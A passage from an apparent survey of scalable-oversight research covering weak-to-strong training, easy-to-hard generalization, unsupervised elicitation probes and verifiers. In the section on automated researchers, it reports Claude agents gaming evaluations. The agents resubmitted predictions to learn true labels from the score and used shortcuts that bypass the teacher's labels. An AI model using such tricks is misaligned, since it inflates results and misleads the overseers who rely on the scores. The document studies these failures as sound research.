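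Le's group suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels overwrites broadly useful features from pretraining, so their method penalizes the student for moving its internal representations too far from their starting point. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one case, a student trained on one helpfulness dataset beat its supervisor on another by 4.41 points, up from 0.60. This is consistent with the student's advantage lying in knowledge that the supervisor lacks. Still, one student trained with the method did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar helpfulness dataset, so keeping the pretrained features is not always enough.

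### Where the analogy with human supervisors breaks

The weak models in these experiments stand in for people, and the strong ones for systems that surpass people. Burns and colleagues name two main ways this setup could make their results too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, so a model trained on human labels might learn to reproduce human judgement, including its mistakes. The strong models tested in 2023, by contrast, were rather bad at imitating their weak supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues add that people's errors may differ in kind from those of small models.

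The other problem is that the students had probably seen people perform these tasks well during pretraining. Many science questions and answers are on the internet, but no text shows a superhuman system at work. To check how much this matters, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. These students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, so the method does not depend on seeing correct answers in pretraining. But classifying photographs is a checkable task, and the experiment leaves open whether the same method could elicit superhuman judgement about a research plan or a policy.

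Burns's group also measured only how accurately a reward model predicts preferences. They did not train a chatbot against the reward model, which would have shown whether the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

A more speculative appendix lists assumptions that would have to hold for the method to help align a superhuman system. One is that a concept such as honesty is natural enough to the model for weak labels to elicit it. Another is that developers can avoid catastrophic outcomes without first settling hard questions about human values and how to combine them. On that view, the method has to work for questions like whether a statement is true or a program is safe to run, and the poor result on chat preferences matters less. That result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use weak-to-strong training on the preferences themselves.

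## Methods tuned on chat preferences and then tried on mathematics and code

Of the three settings tested in 2023, plain weak-to-strong training did worst on preferences between chatbot replies, where it usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had recovered nearly all of the gap on a different collection of chat preferences. They then tried two of the successful methods on mathematics and code. This study tests transfer in the reverse of the usual direction, since researchers usually start with checkable tasks and hope their methods will carry over to work that is harder to judge.

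### Three testbeds and two small models

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the models differ a lot in ability, the weak one still does better than guessing, and each training run takes less than two hours. On all three testbeds, the models choose between two answers.

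| Testbed | What the model decides | Training data and familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of human ratings | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models |
| Mathematics verification | Whether a solution is right | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, an American competition, in 2024 and 2025 |
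| Code verification | Whether a program is right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The supervisor and student train on separate examples, and the reported PGR covers held-out questions of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. The researchers also tried to remove patterns that give the answers away. On code, for instance, they balanced right and wrong programs at every difficulty level, because otherwise a model could score well by rejecting all solutions to hard problems.

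### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, an unsupervised method that starts from the strong model's untrained answers, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction. The agents designed and ran their own experiments and shared what they found. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

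The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They could invent methods, while the two researchers were tuning existing ones. They could also send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get a PGR back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Choosing the best scorer from many copies favours lucky ones, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck on these test questions.

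The researchers describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The best of these has a PGR of 0.93, slightly below the headline figure of 0.97, and the researchers do not say which method or version achieved the higher score.

| Method | PGR on chat | What it adds to the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | 0.93 | A pattern in the strong model's internal activations, and whether its answers stay the same when the two replies swap places |
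| Posterior labels | 0.78 | The strong model's answers before training |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Whether examples that the strong model represents similarly have the same weak label |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | An order of training: first the half on which the teacher is most confident, then everything |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | How much the strong model's error on each example falls during training |

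Four of the five methods use the strong model to decide which weak labels to trust. The curriculum uses only the teacher's confidence. Its result of 0.68 is surprisingly high, since a method the researchers had tuned by hand also favoured confident labels but did worse. Either the second phase of training or the agents' unlimited access to scores could explain the difference.

### Mathematics transferred better than code

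Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice that of the methods tuned by people. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

For these tests, the researchers could retune a method's settings but not add or remove parts. This makes the 0.94 better evidence of a general method than the 0.97, because the agents had not designed the method around scores on mathematics. But the result comes from only one method on one pair of small models, and retuning allows some fitting to the new data.

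Both transfer tasks have clear answer keys, yet the best method recovered twice as much of the gap on one as on the other. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. This fits theoretical work on weak-to-strong training, in which the student's gain depends on what it learned in pretraining. A method that relies on this knowledge can fail if the student lacks it, even on a task whose answers can be fully checked.

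### How posterior labels correct a teacher

The posterior-label method shows where this dependence comes from. It aims to replace each weak label with a better estimate of the truth before training the student, without using any true labels.

The method begins by prompting the strong model, before any training, to choose the better of two replies, A and B. It repeats the question in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, so three wordings, for example, give six answers. Each answer has a margin, the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to A and to B. The average margin is the strong model's first guess, and the spread of the margins shows how much that guess depends on the wording.

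Next, the method estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each pair, using the teacher's confidence, the size and stability of the strong model's margins, and whether the two models agree. It estimates two rates, which are how often the teacher would choose A if A were better and how often it would choose A if B were better.

Bayes' rule then combines the first guess with the teacher's verdict. If the teacher chose B, the probability that A is really better is

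P(A better | teacher chose B) = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

where p is the strong model's first guess that A is better, m is the chance that the teacher chooses B when A is better, and c is the chance that it chooses B when B is better.

Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.8 of being better, but the teacher chose B. The method estimates that the teacher chooses B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The new label for A is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67, so it favors A despite the teacher's choice. If the strong model had given A a probability of 0.5, the new label would have been 0.33, which still favors B.

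The method then sharpens or softens the new labels according to how certain they are and trains the student on them. It re-estimates the teacher's reliability from the student's predictions and recomputes the labels, doing this twice in total. The 2023 confidence loss also blended the two models' answers, but at any point in training its weights were the same for every example, whereas the weights in posterior labels can vary with how reliable each model seems on that pair.

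The result depends on the strong model's first guess. If the model had given A a probability of 0.8 when B was the better reply, the same arithmetic would have overturned a correct label. An uninformative first guess also makes it impossible to measure the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the strong model gives 0.5 on every pair of a certain kind and the teacher chooses A on 55% of them. The teacher might choose A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% when B is, or only 60% and 50%. Both average 55%, so the weak labels cannot distinguish the more accurate teacher from the less accurate one.

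A model's guesses can also be confident and stable but track the wrong feature. In separate tests of unsupervised methods, Anthropic researchers found that most methods picked up the most prominent feature of the data even when the prompt asked for another. On one set of political statements, that feature was political leaning. A model that reliably preferred the reply with the more agreeable politics would give the same answer however the question was worded and whichever reply came first, and the posterior-label method would count that consistency as a sign of reliability.

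### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried this method at a larger scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and comparisons of how helpful chat replies were. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on the held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method this trial used. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method brought no significant improvement in production. The researchers' technical account calls it one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as posterior labels, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat testbed. The technical account is more specific, and if it is right, the trial does not show whether the method that reached a PGR of 0.97 would work at scale.

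The trial failed at the first step. Sonnet 4's margins on the production comparisons were too small to correct many labels, so the new labels would have stayed close to the teacher's. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompting was at fault. They had the model answer with a single token, A or B, and think that letting it reason first might produce clearer preferences, which is plausible but untested. The production comparisons may also be harder to decide than those in the public datasets, whose makers had removed many of the pairs on which people disagreed. In that case, better prompting would only partly help.

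### Shortcuts that bypass the teacher

The researchers kept mathematics and code for testing, although having the most dependable labels made them natural choices for developing the methods. They did so because agents working on these tasks found ways to raise PGR that used neither the teacher's labels nor the strong model's ability.

On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. If six of ten solutions to the pencil problem end in 350, two in 340 and two in other numbers, a program can mark the first six right and the rest wrong. All ten marks would be correct, without a model judging any of the solutions. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also exploited the way the researchers had collected the programs. The researchers had several language models write them, so that no one model's style would reveal the labels. An agent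 worked out which programs probably came from the same model and which models were more often correct.

The high-scoring shortcuts also worked on the unfamiliar mathematics and code problems, so testing on those problems did not expose them. They presumably worked because correct answers to competition problems also agree with one another, and harder programs can still be run. An experimenter who saw a high PGR on both test sets would reasonably conclude that the student had learned something general from weak supervision. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them.

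These shortcuts come from the same properties that make the answer keys good. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so independent solutions tend to converge on it. Anyone can observe what code does by running it. A developer who only needed to mark mathematics homework correctly could count answers and would not need weak-to-strong training. But counting works badly on the tasks people want an oversight method for. If seven of ten policy memos recommend closing a rural hospital, the other three may still have the better argument.

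On mathematics and code, a method can succeed without any supervision by choosing the most common answer or running the program. PGR cannot detect this because it only compares accuracies. This problem is separate from the usual worry about clean answer keys, which is that mathematics makes supervision look easier than it is. The transferred methods are less likely to have succeeded without supervision, because the agents developed them on pairs of chat replies, where there is usually no common answer to count and often no program to run, and the researchers could not add such a step afterwards.

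The best-known possible shortcut for predicting chat preferences is length, since people and models often favour longer replies. Length is of limited use in these datasets, because its correlation with helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 is only 0.08, and RM-Bench by design pairs short correct replies with long wrong ones. The agents did find one trick that works on any task with two options. For each of the five predictions they were least sure of, they changed that prediction alone, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the true label. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

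The researchers recommend developing methods on several datasets at once and testing them on new ones. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve scores on several publicly available safety benchmarks at the same time, which should make a trick specific to one dataset less useful.

### How much of the chat key is preference?

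Many of the chat labels record whether a reply is correct, so the direction of transfer is less clear than the names of the testbeds suggest. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated replies separately for helpfulness and correctness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.94. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew 12% of its comparisons from science and engineering and another 22% from code, with specialists as annotators.

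The benchmarks used for the unfamiliar tasks rely even more on correctness. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had a model insert a factual error into a good reply to make the bad one. In one pair, the good reply says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the bad one differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". Of the benchmark's 1,327 items, 757 are mathematics or code, with labels from known answers and unit tests. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose tests of accuracy rather than human preferences because preferences are subjective. One section penalises a reward model for strongly preferring one right answer to another, such as "red" over "green" when the question asks for a colour of the rainbow.

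Wen and colleagues do not say which parts of the two benchmarks they used. If they used all of them, much of the "chat preference" score already measured mathematics, code and factual accuracy, which makes the 0.94 on mathematics less surprising. In that case, the study would show transfer from a mix of correctness and taste to correctness alone.

Both benchmarks have sections on safety, which cover when a model should refuse a request and so involve values. RewardBench 2 keeps that section conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. The HelpSteer datasets reduce disagreement more directly, to keep the training data clean. For each HelpSteer3 comparison, three to five people gave scores from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. Suppose five people give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2.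 The last three are closest together and average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset records that the second reply is better, even though two of the five people clearly preferred the first.

The researchers dropped a comparison if even the three closest scores differed by more than two points, because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something. HelpSteer2 used similar rules. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first round of ratings to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators and outlying ratings. It reached 0.79 after they also discarded the tenth of the samples with the widest disagreement. They excluded about half of all ratings in the process, though they recognised that some differences between annotators reflected individual preferences rather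 than mistakes.

A PGR of 0.97 on such data is an achievement for a method that must learn from poor labels, even allowing for the agents' repeated access to scores. But the ceiling model learned from the same filtered ratings, so if those ratings favour one group's taste, a student can reach a PGR of 1 by learning that taste perfectly. In the example of the five annotators, a student that agreed with the two who preferred the first reply would lose a point.

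## Easy-to-hard generalization and a test on less tidy data

Weak-to-strong training uses faulty labels, easy-to-hard generalization uses reliable labels on easier examples, and unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels. The last two approaches did well on standard datasets in 2024 and 2025. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested them on data with complications that are likely to arise in real oversight, and no method reliably handled any of these complications.

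### Easy examples, hard questions

Hase and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization on four sets of questions and sorted each set by measures of human difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt and then asked a hard question. The examples were all easy in one condition and all hard in another, and in a third the model got no examples. Their score, the supervision gap recovered, works like PGR but takes the model's accuracy without examples as its floor:

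gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after seeing easy examples, hard examples or none.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| Mathematics, science and computing (part of MMLU) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
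| Yes-or-no trivia (StrategyQA) | One or two facts to combine | Four or five facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | Two or three steps | Six to eleven steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Hase's group conclude that easy examples recover 70–100% of the gap, but only the school-science estimate is precise. The interval for trivia runs from −21% to 165%, so easy examples could have been useless there or better than hard ones. The hard test sets outside school science had only 333 to 603 questions, and the gap was sometimes small. On MMLU as a whole, for example, ten examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. On test questions of every difficulty, the estimates were more precise and ranged from 87% to 100%.

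Ten examples cannot teach a model college physics. The researchers think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. They also checked whether the examples merely show the model how to format an answer. Trivial questions in the same format did not work as well as the best real examples, so format alone does not explain the result.

Easy data can even be the better choice when hard questions are difficult to label. On the MMLU questions, a model trained on easy examples with 10% of the labels wrong did better than one trained on hard examples with 20% wrong. But easy data seems to help less when it is much easier than the test questions. Eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

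All of these questions have agreed answers. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific questions. It is also unclear what an easy example would teach about value-laden questions. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun, so a developer could label that example with confidence. Deciding whether to close a rural hospital is hard because it requires trading one good against another, and examples without a tradeoff don't show how to do that.

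### Grading problems harder than the training set

Sun and colleagues reasoned that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so a verifier's ability might carry over to harder problems better than a solver's. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained both the solver and the verifier on levels 1–3, then tested them on levels 4 and 5 as well. In most versions, the verifier learned by scoring each step of a solution.

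The verifier's scores can be used to weight votes. Suppose a model writes seven solutions to the pencil problem, four ending in 340 and three in 350, the correct answer. A simple majority vote gives 340. If the verifier scores each of the four at 0.2 and each of the three at 0.6, the totals are 0.8 for 340 and 1.8 for 350, so the weighted vote gives 350.

Weighted voting beat majority voting, and the gap was larger on harder problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems from all levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave at most 46.0% for a model of that size trained on easy problems. The approach also worked on code, where a verifier trained on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs. This raised the share of problems solved from 8% with a single program to 13%. On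 the 100 hardest problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

Sun's team also used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a smaller solver. This solver reached 34.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier result from a model trained on problems of all levels. However, most of the improvement from this training was on easy problems. The solver's score rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems (23 more of 238) and from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones (3 more of 262). In a second experiment with different training data, the gains were 41 easy problems and 7 hard ones.

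So the verifier was good at choosing among solutions to hard problems, but training on its scores taught the solver little about solving them. Access to the answers might not have helped much either. A solver trained without a verifier, and rewarded for correct final answers at every level, solved only 13.4% of the hard problems. The researchers did use some hard labels, though, since they chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 separate problems from all five levels.

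### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without easy labels too. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a dataset for itself and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for labels that fit together, in the sense that the model could predict each one from all the others. Each set of labels gets a score:

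U = α · P − I

P is mutual predictability. To compute it, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model the remaining examples with their labels, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label, and adds up the results. I is the number of contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same problem are both marked right. α sets the balance between the two terms.

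Suppose the dataset is four proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, two right and two wrong. If the labels mark them correctly, a model that can do some arithmetic can use the pattern to predict each hidden label, perhaps with probability 0.9, so P = 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern, the model might give each one 0.5, so P = 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77. The correct labels score higher, although nobody told the algorithm which solutions were right. The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent the algorithm from marking every solution "right", which would also make the labels easy to predict.

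Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and works through the data one example at a time. It gives each example the label the model rates most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a poor starting point.

| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
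|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school word problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question right? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which of two chat replies is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rating per pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

On these figures, the method did about as well on chat preferences as on mathematics, relative to the alternative. But for chat, the correct answer was defined as the majority view of four raters, and the comparison model was trained on the judgments of single raters. The result shows that the model's own judgments matched the majority slightly better than the comparison model's did. It doesn't show which reply was better when the raters disagreed.

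In a larger trial with Claude Sonnet 4, Wen's 2025 group trained one reward model on Claude's own labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and another on human labels, then used each to train a chatbot. The two chatbots scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, the opposite of what one would expect if the method depended on checkable answers. The group suspects that its human labels were better on mathematics and code. The scores also came from another Anthropic reward model, so the higher marks for chat don't establish that people would have preferred those replies.

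Internal coherence maximization fails when the model doesn't already associate the concept the developer wants with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance because it doesn't associate mentions of the sun with a poem's quality. That preference is deliberately odd, but the priorities of a particular town or patient may be just as hard to infer from general text.

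Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* also applied the algorithm to three sets of moral questions, partly because people with different moral frameworks would not agree on an answer key. The algorithm doesn't need a key during training, but it may still have to choose between frameworks. A strict rule-follower and someone who weighs consequences could each label a set of dilemmas coherently. The score would then favour whichever framework's labels the model can predict better, which is not a reason to think that framework is right.

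In a follow-up, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared internal coherence maximization with simpler methods and found limits on ordinary tasks as well. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, true labels improved the model more than unsupervised ones did. They suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, whereas elicitation can only use what it has already learned. They also warn that these methods may fail where people hold a prominent, consistent but false belief, because a model trained on human text could predict that belief as easily as a true one.

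### A probe that looks for consistency

Another way to do without labels is to use the model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it produces while reading a sentence. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. If the model represents true and false statements differently, some choice of weights should give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. Finding such weights is routine with labels, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find them without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

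CCS starts by writing each claim in two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". For the claim that 350 pencils remain, the "Yes" version is true and the "No" version is false. The method records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", because otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. Finally, it adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

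L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version being true, and p⁻ is the same for the "No" version. Since exactly one version is true, the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the first term penalises the probe when they don't. A probe could satisfy this term by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

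Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A probe that detected whether a claim was left-wing could also give opposite, confident answers to the "Yes" and "No" versions, and its loss would be just as low. Swapping true and false throughout also leaves the loss unchanged. In their comparisons, Wen's group and Canavan's group both read the probe in whichever direction scored better against the answer key. CCS still did much worse than internal coherence maximization in Wen's tests, scoring 67% on the mathematics solutions, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on the chat replies.

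Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already shown that CCS can learn the wrong feature. For instance, when the prompt included a character's opinion, the probe could detect whether a statement agreed with that character. Their examples were fairly artificial and concerned only unsupervised methods.

### A professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Some methods only use prompts, such as bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and then sees them as worked examples when it labels more, over several rounds. Its labels are about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization, but take much less compute to produce. Other methods use probes, including CCS and a simpler probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction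 along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The easy and hard tasks differ more than in most of the tests by Hase's group, especially when the hard task is to classify political statements or computer commands.

For the first challenge, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, pairs of solutions to school word problems and asked which was right. They then added a feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the feature carried no information about which solution was right. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and in a third, it was written in the past or future tense.

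The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. The researchers think the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features to the model, meaning the easiest for an unsupervised method to find.

These are still arithmetic problems with a clean answer key. The methods did better in earlier tests on the same problems partly because nothing in the data competed with correctness, so reporting only those results would have overstated how well they perform even on arithmetic. On judgement-heavy tasks, competing features are usually part of the material. A policy memo, for example, has a political slant and cites authorities, and a developer can't remove these features to make the test fairer.

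The political statements show the same problem more clearly. They came from LIAR, a collection of claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each is labeled for accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated in the test. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still followed leaning more closely than accuracy.

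A small model that answers without writing out any reasoning may be unable to judge whether many of these claims are accurate, which leaves it little to go on but their politics. This could explain part of the failure, but it fits less well with results on a second dataset, comments from news sites, where the model needed only the text itself. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting did better, although it had failed on the political statements. The PCA ensembles failed on the comments after avoiding the problem on the political statements.

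### Training data with almost no bad examples

Standard test sets usually contain about as many right answers as wrong ones, but someone searching a company's systems for malicious code will find that nearly everything is harmless. For the second challenge, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands in which an AI agent either only did its job or also downloaded and ran dummy malware. They varied the training set so that 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

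When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. That probe never uses the command data in training, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. It is surprising that a probe trained on comparisons between numbers can detect malware at all, and the data may have contained an unintended clue. A weaker AI model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could gain some accuracy by detecting who wrote the commands.

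On school mathematics, the effect of imbalance depended on its direction. CCS and the PCA probe did significantly worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was right, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. The researchers call the second result surprising and do not explain it. Subtracting the two averages offers only a partial explanation. If every solution is right, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction should remove the difference in truth along with the difference between the words. That would explain the first result, but the same failure should then occur when every solution is wrong.

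In practice, a developer without labels doesn't know how balanced the data is. The researchers suggest that the developer could label the data roughly with a weak classifier and then resample it to balance it. They add that if a salient feature misled the classifier, resampling would balance the data on that feature instead.

### As sure about gun rights as about arithmetic

The third challenge bears most directly on value-laden tasks. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school word problems with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives, such as that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic personal liberty. They edited the claims so that no fact could settle them. A good method would give right solutions a very high truth score, wrong solutions a very low one, and the political claims something in between.

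To measure this, they compared how widely the scores spread on each kind of item. If G is the set of scores on mathematics and P the set on politics, then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / (½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²)

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when half come from each set. Suppose four mathematics solutions score 4, 4, −4 and −4, so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 16. The result then depends on the political scores:

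| Scores on four political claims | Mean | Variance | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 / (8 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.94 |
| 4, 4, −4, −4 | 0 | 16 | 8 / (8 + 8 + 0) = 0.50 |
| 7, 7, 5, 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 / (8 + 0.5 + 9) = 0.46 |

In the first row, the method scores mathematical claims decisively and political claims near the middle, as it should. In the second, it scores both equally decisively. In the third, it scores all the political claims as true, and the low value comes from the distance between the two averages.

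Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.60, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.60 means the scores on political claims spread about 82% as widely as those on mathematics. The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated the mathematics from the political claims, as in the third row. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics but was overconfident about the political claims. An ensemble of PCA probes weighted by their performance on easy data did poorly on mathematics.

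A probe trained with full labels did much better. The researchers had trained it to output 0.5 on political claims, so the model's activations evidently contain enough information to treat the two kinds of question differently. But the probe could use that information only because someone had labeled which claims were normative, and the other methods had no such labels. A supervisor who had tested one of those other methods only on mathematics would have seen a good score and had no warning that it would give confident verdicts on gun rights.

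The choice to treat a middling score as ideal for every normative claim is reasonable here because the claims come from opposite sides of live political disputes. It would not suit all moral claims, since most people would not call a model overconfident for rejecting the claim that cruelty is good. On a mixed set, an experimenter would first have to decide which claims deserve a confident answer, and would need an answer key for that decision too.

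### Two remedies that helped only sometimes

Canavan and colleagues tried combining easy-to-hard training with an unsupervised method, CCS. They trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the unlabelled hard examples plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. The easy labels specify which concept the probe should learn, but training on them alone may not generalize to the hard task. CCS uses examples from the hard task directly, but on its own it may lead the probe to learn the wrong concept.

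Their other remedy was to combine up to 256 probes, on the theory that at least one would track truth. They used either random probes or the main PCA directions, and weighted them in two ways. One method gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled data. The other relied on consensus and reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples. The consensus method is weak when most probes respond to political leaning, because they will then agree about that rather than about truth.

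Both remedies sometimes beat the existing methods, as the PCA ensembles did on the political statements, but neither was reliable. The researchers also tried a fix that Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. It groups similar examples and subtracts each group's average, which should remove any feature the whole group shares. This fix made little difference when the prompt contained the professor's opinion.

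The study's limits may make the methods look worse in some respects and better in others. It left out methods that fine-tune the model itself, including the full version of internal coherence maximization and weak-to-strong training, and some of these might do better. It used only Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and did not let them reason in writing, which would probably help on arithmetic. The mixture of word problems and political claims is also unrealistic, and the sharp difference between the two led some methods to sort items by source. In real work, a single report may contain both facts and value judgements, often in the same sentence, which could make them harder to tell apart. The study also used the answer key to decide which way round to read the unsupervised probes, so those results are somewhat better than a developer without labels could expect.

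Larger models may solve some of these problems. The easy-to-hard probe detected malicious commands much better on the larger Llama than on the smaller one. The researchers compared the two models only on the commands, not on the professor's opinion or the political statements, so it is unclear whether greater ability would make truth more salient in those tests or only make the competing features easier to find.

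## Learned verifiers and judges who cannot solve the problem themselves

The methods in the previous section are meant to reveal what a model itself treats as true. A learned verifier instead assesses another model's work. Researchers first built such verifiers for school mathematics and now use similar judges on research reports, medical answers and legal essays, where there is often no single correct answer to train on.

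### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Consider again the solution to the pencil problem in which two errors cancel:

| Step | Is it right? | Score a step verifier might give |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 24 = 240 | Yes | 0.99 |
| 7 × 24 = 158 | No, it is 168 | 0.10 |
| 240 + 158 = 398 | Yes, given the line above | 0.95 |
| 398 − 58 = 350 | No, it is 340 | 0.15 |

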